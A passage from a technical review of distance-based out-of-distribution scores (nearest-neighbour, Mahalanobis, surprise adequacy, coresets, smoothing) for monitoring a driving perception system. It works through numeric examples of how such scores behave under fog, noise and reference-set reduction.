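Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to neural networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. For each image, they take one vector from an image classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, and scale it to length 1. They then measure the Euclidean distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training images and call the image OOD if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using only familiar images, typically so that 95% of them have distances below it.

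The main comparison was with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the centre of each class. The figures below are FPR95, here meaning the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar images are accepted. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1,000 kinds. Contrastive training teaches a network to place images of the same class close together.

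| Familiar images and training | Mahalanobis | *k*-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive training | 63.2% | 38.5% |

The nearest-neighbour score was better in every row, but on ImageNet it still missed more than a third of the unfamiliar images with contrastive training and more than half with standard training. Using the mean of the *k* distances instead of *dₖ* made almost no difference.

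Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in the ImageNet test with contrastive training, so without it almost every unfamiliar image must have been accepted as familiar. The network tended to give familiar images longer vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even if they point in nearly the same direction. Two vectors of length 10 that point 10 degrees apart are separated by a distance of 1.7, the same as two vectors of length 2 that point 50 degrees apart. SIFT includes this scaling as its last step, but engineers who take descriptors from a detector's backbone have to add it themselves.

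*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) applied the feature scaling used by Sun and colleagues to the Mahalanobis distance. Across 44 ImageNet models, the scaling consistently improved the Mahalanobis score, which then outperformed nearest-neighbour search on scaled features. Much of the advantage that Sun and colleagues found therefore seems to come from the scaling rather than from the nearest-neighbour search. This may not carry over to patches of street scenes, because the Mahalanobis score in these tests relies on class labels for whole images, which patches lack.

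### From many distances to one score

Sun and colleagues compute one distance per image. A monitor with local descriptors computes hundreds and has to combine them into a disparity score. Suppose each camera frame has 200 descriptors. On an ordinary street, all 200 lie at a distance of 0.3 from the reference set. If a dog stands at the roadside, the 10 descriptors on the dog lie at 0.9 and the other 190 lie at 0.3. At night, all 200 lie at 0.45. In a fourth frame, again of an ordinary street, one stray descriptor lies at 0.9, perhaps because of a reflection, and the other 199 lie at 0.3.

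| Score | Ordinary street | Dog | Night | One stray descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean of squares | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the ten largest | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Share of unmatched descriptors (above 0.6) | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.5% |

Night is easy to detect from the mean distance, but the dog barely changes it. The mean varies by more than 0.03 between real streets, so no threshold on it would separate the dog from ordinary variation. Squaring the distances before averaging, as Boiman and colleagues do, gives the dog more weight, but not enough to separate it.

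The maximum flags both the dog and the stray descriptor, without distinguishing between them. It also tends to grow with the number of descriptors. If each familiar descriptor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing beyond 0.9 by accident, a frame with 200 descriptors has an 18% chance of containing at least one that does, and a frame with 2,000 has an 86% chance. A busy street would then tend to score higher than an empty one just because it produces more descriptors.

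The mean of the ten largest distances is a reasonable compromise, but the number ten may be too closely fitted to this example. A dog further away may have only three descriptors, which would lower the score to 0.48, barely above that of an ordinary night image. The share of unmatched descriptors has a similar weakness and also fails to flag night images, because the distances of all their descriptors stay below the cut-off.

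A monitor can avoid much of this dilution by scoring regions of the frame separately. If a region around the dog contains its 10 descriptors and 2 from the pavement, even the plain mean is 0.8. The monitor can use the detector's boxes as regions, but it should also cover the rest of the frame with a fixed grid, because a detector that misses the dog draws no box around it. Reporting both the whole-frame mean and the highest regional score would cover frame-wide changes such as night as well as small objects such as the dog.

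Taking the maximum distance has worked very well in industrial inspection. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which detects defects in photographs of products. It stores patch features that a pretrained network extracts from images of flawless products, and scores a new image by the largest nearest-neighbour distance among its patches, since a single scratched patch is enough to make the product defective. Its AUROC was about 99% on MVTec AD, a public set of images covering 15 kinds of products and materials. PatchCore also multiplies the maximum by a factor between 0 and 1, which is higher if the matched reference patch is itself rare. Roth and colleagues found this more robust than the maximum alone. In *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection* (2023), a single nearest neighbour without the factor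 did slightly better, so the factor is probably not essential.

Street scenes are much harder to score by their maximum patch distance than factory photographs. A flawless screw looks nearly the same in every photograph, but an ordinary street always contains a few patches unlike anything in the training set, and any one of them can raise the maximum.

### Distance to a centre

The simplest alternative to searching for neighbours is to measure the distance from *x* to the average of all the reference descriptors. It needs almost no storage, but it assumes that familiar descriptors form a round cloud. The Mahalanobis distance allows the cloud to be stretched:

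*D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*

Here *μ* is the average and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training data spread in each direction and how the directions are related. The formula measures distance in units of that spread. If the descriptors have a standard deviation of 0.3 in one direction and 0.05 in another, a shift of 0.15 counts as 0.5 in the wide direction and 3 in the narrow one. With labelled classes, the usual version computes a separate average for each class and one shared covariance matrix, and the score is the smallest distance to any class average.

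For 128-number SIFT descriptors, the average and the covariance matrix take about 66 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a full reference set. However, the Mahalanobis distance can fail when the descriptors form separate groups. If half of the reference descriptors come from asphalt and half from leaves, their average lies between the two groups, where there may be no training data at all. A strange patch whose descriptor falls at that average still gets the lowest possible score. Using a separate average for each class would fix this, but it requires class labels, which detected boxes have and patches don't. The Mahalanobis distance therefore suits a monitor that checks boxes better than one that checks the whole frame.

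Müller and Hein show that the Mahalanobis score's performance depends heavily on the cloud's shape, even with class labels. They tested the unscaled score on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects that ImageNet doesn't include. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it missed 31.3% of these photographs with one strong network and 58.2% with another that was better at classifying. With the second network, the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than they would in a Gaussian cloud, and images with short vectors got low scores whether they were familiar or not. Plain black or single-coloured images often give short vectors, so the score tends to accept them. In a car, the same effect would let a covered camera pass as familiar. Scaling the vectors to length 1 largely removes the problem.

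### Rescaled distances

Other methods also account for how tightly the reference samples are packed around the nearest neighbour. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, divides the nearest-neighbour distance by a measure of their spacing. Suppose a leaf patch lies 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, in a region where reference samples are typically 0.5 apart, and an oil stain lies 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, in the asphalt region, where they are typically 0.1 apart. The leaf has the larger plain distance, but the stain has the larger rescaled score, 3 compared with 1.

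Wilkinghoff and Tan show that the training density and the size of the reference set largely cancel out in such a ratio. Using the ratio improved detection in their tests on machine sounds.

Ahmadian and colleagues also take direction into account. In their example, the familiar data lie along a curve, and two new points are equally far from the same neighbour, one further along the curve and the other off to the side. Plain nearest-neighbour distance gives both the same score. Their method fits a small Gaussian to about ten training points around that neighbour, so that a shift in a direction in which the familiar data vary adds little to the distance. It then compares the result with that from a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, to reduce the influence of features such as brightness that don't help to recognise a new kind of object. On closely related classes, such as unfamiliar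 species among known birds, the method was considerably better than plain nearest-neighbour distance. Reducing the influence of brightness would be a mistake in a monitor that should also react to darkness.

In *Local Novelty Detection in Multi-class Recognition Problems*, Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2015) summarised each image as a histogram of visual words based on SIFT features. For each test image, they fitted a new model to only the few hundred most similar training images. With ten known and ten unknown classes from Caltech-256, the best AUROC was 0.685. Scoring an image took up to a second with 5,000 training images, which is too slow for a car.

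Local rescaling does not always help. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with contrastive training, the local outlier factor, a classic score of this kind, missed 40.1% of the unfamiliar images, while the plain *k*-th-neighbour distance missed 11.1%.

Rescaling can also remove a useful warning in a car. If only 1% of the training images show night, the night descriptors in the reference set are sparse, and new night images lie at larger distances. Rescaling cancels this effect, so a night street scores about the same as a day street. But the detector also had few night images to learn from, so the larger distance was a valid warning. PatchCore's extra factor does the opposite, raising the score if the matched reference patch is rare. Plain distance seems the better default for deciding whether the detector has seen enough similar images, while rescaled distance seems better for finding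 a strange object within a night scene.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted a way to choose good test inputs for neural networks. Their distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares the network's activations on a new input *x* with its activations on the training set. If the network assigns *x* to class *c*, the computation finds the nearest training input of that class, *xₐ*. It then finds *x_b*, the training input nearest to *xₐ* that belongs to any other class, and divides one distance by the other:

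*DSA(x) = ‖x − xₐ‖ / ‖xₐ − x_b‖*

where the symbols stand for the activation vectors. Note that the second distance starts from *xₐ*, not from the new input. For example, suppose that the detector reports a pedestrian whose nearest training pedestrian lies at 0.4. If the nearest example of another class lies 0.8 from that training pedestrian, DSA is 0.5. If a cyclist lies only 0.5 from it, DSA is 0.8, although the new pedestrian is exactly as far from the training data as before.

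DSA therefore mixes unfamiliarity with closeness to a class boundary. The network is more likely to choose the wrong class near a boundary, so DSA may be better at predicting errors than at recognising fog. A later section covers an industrial test of DSA. Because DSA needs classes, Kim and colleagues did not apply it to tasks such as predicting a steering angle. In a detector, it can score the boxes but not the background patches, where a missed object such as a dog would be. It also depends heavily on which layer supplies the activations. Weiss and colleagues cite a case from the original work in which using a different layer of the same network reduced the AUROC for OOD inputs from 0.99 to 0.82.

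### Combining neighbours with a centre

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines a nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance. It converts each distance into a logarithmic confidence, where higher means more familiar, and adds the two without weights. The neighbour search uses the feature vector from the penultimate layer, scaled to length 1. The Mahalanobis part uses only the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer, which makes its covariance matrix small and fast to use.

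The extreme values restore some of the magnitude information that scaling to length 1 removes. This might matter in fog, if weaker contrast weakens activations, but the tests used ordinary image collections and scanned documents. The table gives AUROC in per cent. "Near" means unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" means clearly different ones.

| Familiar images | Near: neighbours only | Near: combined | Far: neighbours only | Far: combined |
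|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 81.4 | 98.0 | 98.4 |

The combination helps with clearly different images but changes little for similar ones, and is slightly worse on CIFAR-100. The gain was larger on the documents, where wrong decisions fell from 79 to 39 out of 500. The whole computation took about 5 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. For a new detector, the nearest-neighbour score alone is a sensible baseline, and a centre-based score takes little enough computation to try alongside it.

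### What the reference set costs

Local descriptors make the reference set very large. For example, a training set of 100,000 images with 500 SIFT descriptors each yields 50 million descriptors. Each descriptor has 128 numbers, so at one byte per number the set takes up 6.4 gigabytes. Exhaustive search compares all 500 descriptors of a new frame with all 50 million, at 128 multiply-adds per comparison, or 3.2 trillion multiply-adds per frame. At ten frames a second, that is 32 trillion per second, on a computer that also has to run the detector. Vision transformer patch descriptors need even more storage and computation, because each image has more of them and each contains more numbers.

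| Reference set from 100,000 images | Memory | Multiply-adds per frame, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT, 500 per image, all kept | 6.4 GB | 3.2 trillion |
| SIFT, 1% kept | 64 MB | 32 billion |
| Transformer patches, 1,200 per image, 384 bytes each, all kept | 46 GB | 55 trillion |
| Transformer patches, 1% kept | 460 MB | 550 billion |

Engineers can shrink the reference set, search it less thoroughly, or both. Reducing the reference set *R* to a subset *S* can't lower the measured distance, because every descriptor in *S* is also in *R*. A search that misses the true nearest neighbour can't lower it either, because it returns another stored descriptor that is at least as far away. The same is true of the distance to the *k*-th neighbour and the mean distance to *k* neighbours, as long as *k* stays the same. It is also true of all the scores in the frame example above, because none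 of them falls when a distance rises.

At a fixed threshold, these shortcuts can therefore cause extra false alarms but can't suppress a true one. To stop the false alarms, however, engineers have to raise the threshold, and some unfamiliar objects that used to trigger an alarm may then fall below it. For example, if a reduced reference set raises the distance of a familiar patch from 0.1 to 0.3 and that of a dog patch from 0.9 to 0.92, the gap available for the threshold shrinks from 0.8 to 0.62.

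### Choosing which descriptors to keep

The easiest way to shrink the reference set is to keep a random part of it. When Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10 to match, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. But ImageNet has about 1,000 images of each class, so around ten of each remained. In driving data, random sampling can remove rare objects entirely. If horse-drawn carriages account for 50 of the 50 million descriptors, a random 1% sample has a 60% chance of keeping none of them. The monitor would then flag every carriage as unfamiliar, even though the detector was trained on some.

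Greedy coreset selection, which PatchCore uses, avoids this. It starts with any descriptor, then repeatedly adds the one furthest from everything selected so far, until the set reaches the desired size. The aim is to minimise the largest distance from a discarded descriptor to the nearest one kept. Finding the best selection is computationally intractable, so the greedy method approximates it.

Once the selection is finished, engineers can calculate the largest gap, *δ*. By the triangle inequality, the measured nearest-neighbour distance is at most *δ* more than the true one. With *δ* = 0.2, a true distance of 0.3 is measured as a value between 0.3 and 0.5. As *LUMIN* (2026) notes, random selection gives no such limit.

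When Roth and colleagues used coreset selection to keep 1% of the patches from the factory images, the AUROC fell only from 99.1% to 99.0%, and the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. Fewer than 30% of the patches in the full set were ever the nearest neighbour of a test patch, so most were redundant. Coreset selection did better than random selection of the same number of patches.

The selection is slow because the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of patches. Choosing 1% of 50 million descriptors takes about 25 trillion calculations. However, engineers do this only once, before the car drives, while an exhaustive search of all 50 million descriptors needs as many calculations for every 1,000 camera frames. To save time, Roth and colleagues also shortened the vectors by random projection during selection.

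A more serious problem is that the greedy method picks outliers early, such as lens flares, corrupted images and the one unlabelled dog, because they are far from everything else. Weiss and colleagues tried the opposite approach, keeping the least surprising examples of each class first. This removes noise but would also remove the carriage. Their other proposal is close to a coreset. When two training examples of the same predicted class lie within a small distance *ε* of each other, it removes one of them, which can raise a nearest-neighbour distance by at most *ε*. This is an obvious first step for video data, which contains many near-duplicates.

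Using a coreset and removing near-duplicates both even out the spacing between the stored descriptors. The *k*-th-neighbour distance then reflects only how far a region is from *x*, and no longer how many training examples the region contained. This leaves little reason to use more than one neighbour, and engineers should remove outliers by other means.

### Compression and approximate search

Compression keeps all the descriptors but stores each one less precisely. Product quantisation, a common method, cuts a 128-number SIFT vector into, for example, 16 pieces of 8 numbers and replaces each piece with the most similar of 256 standard pieces. Each piece then takes one byte and each descriptor 16, which shrinks the reference set from 6.4 gigabytes to 0.8. Removing descriptors can never make a distance smaller, but compression can make it larger or smaller because it moves the stored vectors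 slightly. A smaller distance can make an unfamiliar object look familiar, so the engineers should measure how far the vectors move before they rely on the score.

Approximate search saves time by examining only the part of the reference set where the nearest neighbour probably lies. McCann and Lowe used several randomised search trees, which divide the descriptors into smaller and smaller groups. Each query follows the branches to the most promising groups and checks a fixed number of descriptors there. Checking more descriptors makes the search more accurate but slower. With 1,000 checks per query, a frame of 500 descriptors needs about 64 million multiply-adds, roughly 50,000 times fewer than exhaustive search, plus the steps through the trees.

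When Roth and colleagues combined approximate search with product quantisation on the full set of patches, the AUROC fell from 99.1% to 98.0%, and the search was slower than exhaustive search in the 1% coreset. If that holds for street scenes, engineers should reduce the reference set first and approximate the search only if it is still too slow.

Scores that divide one distance by another need separate checks because shortcuts can lower them as well as raise them. In the pedestrian example, DSA was 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If the reduced reference set no longer contains the nearest example of another class, the second distance might grow to 1.0, and DSA would fall to 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.4. Locally rescaled distances can also fall, because sparser reference data enlarge the divisor.

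## Where the score is noisy or not smooth

Two camera frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same street, so their disparity scores should be almost the same. The distance to a fixed reference set changes continuously, but it has kinks where a rising score abruptly starts to fall. Extracting descriptors from the image can also make the score jump, because algorithms such as SIFT and ORB select keypoints with thresholds, and a keypoint can disappear from one frame to the next. A smoother distance formula would not remove these jumps.

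Published frame-by-frame traces of nearest-neighbour scores are rare, and none was found for SIFT or ORB. The claims below about those two algorithms' scores therefore come from their definitions and from arithmetic, not from road measurements.

### Kinks in the distance

Suppose a descriptor moves from *x* to *y* between two frames. The reference descriptor nearest to *x* is at most ‖x − y‖ further from *y*, by the triangle inequality, and the same argument works in the other direction. So:

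*|d₁(x) − d₁(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖*

If the descriptor moves by 0.02, its nearest-neighbour distance changes by at most 0.02, even if a different reference descriptor becomes the nearest. The same limit applies to the *k*-th-neighbour distance and the mean distance to *k* neighbours.

The slope is another matter. Imagine descriptors that consist of a single number, and a reference set that contains only 0 and 10.

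| New descriptor | Nearest neighbour | Second neighbour | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

On the line between two training points 10 apart, the nearest-neighbour distance rises to 5 at the midpoint and then falls, so its slope jumps from +1 to −1. Averaging the distances to both points removes the kink, but the mean is 5 everywhere between them, so it no longer shows where an input lies. The second-neighbour distance is even worse, because it is lowest at the midpoint, where an input is furthest from the training data.

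Averaging the distances to the nearest neighbours works better with more reference data. Suppose 50 descriptors lie close to 0 and another 50 close to 10. The ten nearest to a new descriptor all come from one group unless it is near the midpoint. As the new descriptor moves from 0 to 10, its mean distance to those ten rises to about 5 and falls again, with a slightly rounded peak. Using more neighbours is therefore safe only while *k* is well below the number of similar training examples. A coreset may keep just one or two descriptors from each familiar region, which brings back the problem in the table.

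A kink in the score has little effect on a monitor that only compares the score with a threshold, but it matters more if a controller reacts to how fast the score is changing.

Scores that divide one distance by another can jump. In the earlier pedestrian example, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was 0.5 or 0.8, depending on how close the matched training pedestrian was to another class. If a new pedestrian is equally far from two such training pedestrians, a tiny change can switch which one is nearest, and DSA then jumps between the two values. Locally rescaled distances and PatchCore's extra factor can jump in the same way because both depend on the surroundings of the matched reference descriptor.

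The limit on how fast the distance changes also has a drawback, because the score can't change much if a dangerous change barely affects the features. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a network that predicts the features of a simulated vehicle's next camera image from the current image and a steering command. The network was trained only on collision-free drives. Close to obstacles, where these drives contain little variety of steering, it learned to predict nearly the same features whatever the command. As the commands moved further from the demonstrated ones, the network increasingly underestimated their effect, yet the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold over the whole range. Another score, the disagreement between several networks, even fell over part of the range for some samples.

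Yu and colleagues also proved when this must happen. In a simplified version, suppose each unit of change in steering moves the true features by at least 1 and the predicted features by at most 0.2, and the score starts 0.1 below its threshold. A change of 0.5 then moves the predicted features by at most 0.1, so there is no alarm, even though the prediction is wrong by at least 0.4. Their experiments concern steering rather than weather, but the argument requires only that features react too weakly, so it would also apply to a backbone whose features change too little as a pedestrian fades into a grey road.

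### Keypoints that come and go

SIFT discards keypoints with contrast below a threshold of 0.03, so a corner whose contrast falls from 0.031 to 0.029 between frames disappears, although the image has hardly changed. The effect on the disparity score depends on the number of other keypoints. In the table below, one keypoint appears at a distance of 0.9 from the reference set, and all the others are at 0.3.

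| Other keypoints | Mean before | Mean after | Maximum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The whole-frame mean is stable on a busy street but becomes unstable on an empty motorway, where there are few keypoints. Scoring small regions made the dog at the roadside visible in the earlier example, but it worsens this instability because each region has even fewer keypoints. A region with none has no mean, so engineers need to decide what the software reports for it. Zero would be a poor choice because a covered lens would then score as perfectly familiar.

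Orientation is a second source of jumps. SIFT creates a separate keypoint for each direction whose peak is at least 80% as strong as the strongest one, so a whole descriptor appears or vanishes when a weaker peak crosses that threshold. Two almost equal peaks can swap rank without causing a jump, because both already have keypoints. ORB gives each keypoint only one orientation, and if the patch's brightness-weighted centre almost coincides with the keypoint, a little noise can rotate that orientation by any angle. All 256 comparisons then use different pixels.

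The distance between binary descriptors also changes in whole bits. One bit out of 256 is a small step, but many bits can flip together in a dim patch. If 100 of the bits compare pairs of points with nearly equal brightness, noise determines those bits, and about 50 of them will differ between two successive frames of an unchanged scene, compared with an average of 128 differing bits for two random strings.

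A monitor that scores the detector's boxes doesn't need keypoints, but its score depends on the detector's thresholds. *CKNN* (2024), a method for finding unusual events in video, detects the objects in each frame and computes nearest-neighbour scores for their appearance and motion. It uses the highest object score as the frame's score, so if the detector misses the highest-scoring object in one frame, the frame's score drops to that of the next highest. The method smooths the scores, but only after processing the entire video, which a car can't do.

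### Noise from the reference set and the features

The score varies more where training data is sparse. Between two reference descriptors 0.2 apart, the nearest-neighbour distance ranges from 0 to 0.1, and between two that are 1.0 apart it ranges from 0 to 0.5. If a training set contains few night drives, one night frame may fall close to a stored frame and the next halfway between two. The score then changes a lot between the two frames, even though the detector is equally poorly trained for both.

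Another difficulty is distance concentration, where distances between high-dimensional vectors become nearly equal. For vectors with *m* independent Gaussian entries, the distances between random pairs vary by only about *1/√(2m)* of their average, which is 50% for 2 entries, 16% for 20 and 6% for 128. The effect is milder in real descriptors than their length suggests, because their entries are correlated. Still, many reference descriptors may be almost equally close, and a little noise can change which of them is nearest. This affects the ratio scores described above but barely changes the plain distance, because the old and new neighbours are almost equally far away.

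Camera noise also raises the score. In a space of many dimensions, a random shift is almost always nearly perpendicular to the line between a descriptor and its neighbour. If the original distance is 0.3 and noise moves the descriptor by 0.15, the new distance is about √(0.3² + 0.15²) = 0.34. Averaging over many descriptors does not cancel this effect, since nearly all the distances increase. A dark frame with amplified sensor noise therefore tends to score higher, which is useful at night, but a new camera with a noisier sensor would also raise the score.

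A hub is a reference descriptor that is the nearest neighbour of many new descriptors. Hubs arise in high dimensions because a point near the middle of the data is closer than average to almost every other point. In a street scene, a hub could be a blurred, greyish patch. Many foggy patches might match it and so have low distances, and removing it to shrink the reference set would raise all their scores at once.

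Approximate search adds errors that change from frame to frame. Two nearly identical descriptors can follow different branches of a search tree, so the search may find the true neighbour of one and miss that of the other. Suppose it misses 5% of the time and each miss adds 0.05 to the distance. Over 200 descriptors, the mean distance rises by about 0.0025 and hardly fluctuates, but the maximum can jump by the full 0.05. Engineers can avoid these errors by searching a small reference set exhaustively. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which detects unfamiliar objects on roads, timed exact search in sets of 1,000 to 100,000 features.

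Retraining the network can change the scores far more than any of this. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained the same image classifier repeatedly with different random seeds. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, averaged 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They used nearest-neighbour distance to separate those photographs from pictures of house numbers. The threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly sorted an average of 19.3% of the other group correctly, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. When they kept one network and varied the test images, the standard deviation was 0.45 points.

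The results also depended on how Szyc and colleagues altered the training images. Nearest-neighbour distance sorted 51.2% of the second group correctly when training used shifted, rotated and rescaled copies, but only 0.1% when it used images with rectangles cut out. These are small images with one label each, so the figures won't carry over to street scenes. But two detectors with the same accuracy could evidently need quite different alarm thresholds, and engineers would not notice this by checking accuracy alone.

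### Why thicker fog can lower the score

The score may not rise steadily as fog thickens. In the example with reference points at 0 and 10, let 0 stand for a pedestrian's coat in clear air and 10 for a patch of overcast sky. As the fog thickens, the coat's descriptor moves away from other coats and towards plain grey, which is common in the training set. The distance to the nearest reference point therefore rises, peaks and then falls. If the reference set also included each patch's position in the frame, the monitor could still react, because sky is unusual at road level.

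When the score is averaged over keypoints, it can fall as the image gets worse, because the most affected keypoints drop out of the average. Suppose a frame in light fog has 100 strong keypoints at a distance of 0.32 and 100 faint ones at 0.50, which gives a mean of 0.41. In thicker fog, the distance of the strong keypoints rises to 0.35 and the faint ones fail the contrast test, so the mean drops to 0.35.

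A network's features can stop changing as its inputs move further from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found on eight datasets of images and text that a network's output tends towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. They also found that, in small classifiers, the features in the later layers shrank as the images were rotated further or made noisier. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) likewise reports that the features of unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the origin. If fog has the same effect on a detector's backbone, all very foggy frames will have similar features, and thicker fog will no longer change the score. The score will level off low if the reference set contains similarly small features, perhaps from images of blank walls,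 and high if it doesn't.

*AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection in aerial search-and-rescue images, identifies a measurable image property that changes steadily with severity for eight of its nine kinds of image damage. Rain is the exception, because its streaks strengthen edges while the veil of distant rain blurs them. A keypoint count could stay level as rain gets heavier for the same reason, with false corners on the streaks replacing real ones on the road.

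The measurements are mixed, and few use nearest-neighbour distance. For the dataset *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 kinds of image damage at five severities to ten short driving clips, and tested a network that estimates the health of the camera. The estimate fell steadily with severity for only 6 of the 12 kinds. In low light it was 0.43 at the mildest level, 0.46 at the middle one and 0.17 at the most severe, so moderately dark images scored as healthier than slightly dark ones. For snow, sensor noise, defocus and image compression, the estimate barely changed with severity. This network was trained to judge damage and does not compare images with a reference set, so its failures show only that such scores can be uneven.

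The best evidence for a steady rise comes from Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They averaged the features of a street-scene network over each image and fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the averages from the training images. The table shows how well the resulting score separated foggy images from images in the training conditions, first for Cityscapes and then for Lost and Found, a set of images of objects lying on roads.

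| Simulated fog density | AUROC, Cityscapes | AUROC, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 88.2% |

Nearest-neighbour distance would probably have shown the same pattern, since its AUROC over all the foggy Cityscapes images was 85.1%, close to the mixture's 84.5%. The score also tracked increasing noise and growing white squares almost perfectly, though Schmidt and colleagues left out squares too small to detect reliably. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar result for a monitor of image degradation on the detector YOLOv10-m. The monitor's scores for clean and damaged images separated more clearly as the damage increased.

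These results make a steady rise plausible for light and moderate fog, but they do not cover the thick fog in which the score might start to fall. By the standard formula, a density of 0.02 per metre still leaves about 150 metres of visibility. Also, AUROC is computed over groups of images, so it can rise while the scores of some scenes fall.

The detector's performance seems to decline more predictably than the score changes. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations at the American standards institute NIST that the detector YOLOv8 became consistently less confident about a stop sign as fog increased from 0 to 67%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that a drone detector lost most of its performance in light to moderate fog, with smaller losses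 in thicker fog. A score that peaks in moderate fog would therefore trigger a warning at about the right time. But it could fall below the threshold again in thick fog, when the detector can detect very little, and a car that starts its journey in thick fog might get no warning at all. Engineers should test many fog levels instead of just clear and foggy, and combine the distances with the keypoint count or a simple measure of contrast.

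### Dense grids and soft minimums

Computing descriptors on a fixed grid solves most of the keypoint problems. Every frame has the same number of descriptors in the same places, so none can appear or vanish between frames. Transformer patches and backbone features already lie on a fixed grid, and *Far Away in the Deep Space* uses such dense features. SIFT can also use a fixed grid, and fixing the orientation of its descriptors removes the orientation jumps.

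The grid creates a new problem in plain areas. SIFT scales each descriptor to length 1, so a patch of clear sky, which contains almost nothing but noise, produces a nearly random vector that changes with every frame. The same can happen with network features that have shrunk towards zero. Skipping patches below some contrast would bring back a threshold, so it is better to reduce a patch's weight gradually as its contrast falls. The grid also does not help when fog turns every patch a grey that resembles the training data.

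A soft minimum removes the kinks at the midpoints between reference descriptors. It replaces the smallest of the *N* distances *dᵢ* with a sum in which close descriptors count most:

*soft minimum = −(1/β) · ln Σᵢ exp(−β dᵢ)*

A larger *β* brings the result closer to the true minimum. In the example with points at 0 and 10, *β* = 1 gives a rounded peak of 4.31 at the midpoint, where the true minimum is 5. Unlike the mean distance to the two neighbours, the result is close to 0 at either end, so it still reflects how close an input is to a training point.

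The smoothed score is biased downward by up to *ln(N)/β*, with the largest bias when all the distances are equal. For a reference set of 500,000 descriptors, *ln(N)* is 13.1, so with *β* = 100 the bias can reach 0.13, which is large if familiar patches typically lie at 0.3. Raising *β* to 1,000 reduces the bias to 0.013 but makes the peak so narrow that the curve is practically as sharp as before. Applying the formula to only the 50 nearest descriptors is a better compromise, with a bias of at most 0.04 at *β* = 100.

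The bias also varies from place to place. Ten copies of the same video frame in the reference set lower the score of similar frames by 0.023, while a patch with a single close neighbour is unaffected. This is partly useful, because conditions that the detector saw often get lower scores. But engineers should remove near-duplicates first, or the repeated frames from a long wait at one red light will make the scores of similar scenes too low.

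Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022) used a related formula in *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They compared each whole camera image with a few dozen stored training images and added up a contribution from each of the nearest ones. Each contribution shrinks with distance and is zero beyond a set limit. Once all the nearest images are beyond that limit, the score is flat, so it can still trigger an alarm but no longer shows whether conditions are getting worse.

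### Smoothing over time

Averaging the score over successive frames reduces noise from every source but adds delay. The simplest method is exponential smoothing, in which each new smoothed score is *a* times the current raw score plus (1 − *a*) times the previous smoothed score. At 30 frames a second with *a* = 0.1, the smoothed score takes about 0.32 seconds (the time constant) to cover 63% of a sudden change. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 9.5 metres in that time.

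| Weight *a* | Remaining noise | Time constant | Distance at 30 m/s | Distance until 90% of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42% | 0.09 s | 2.8 m | 7 m |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0.32 s | 9.5 m | 22 m |
| 0.03 | 12% | 1.09 s | 33 m | 76 m |

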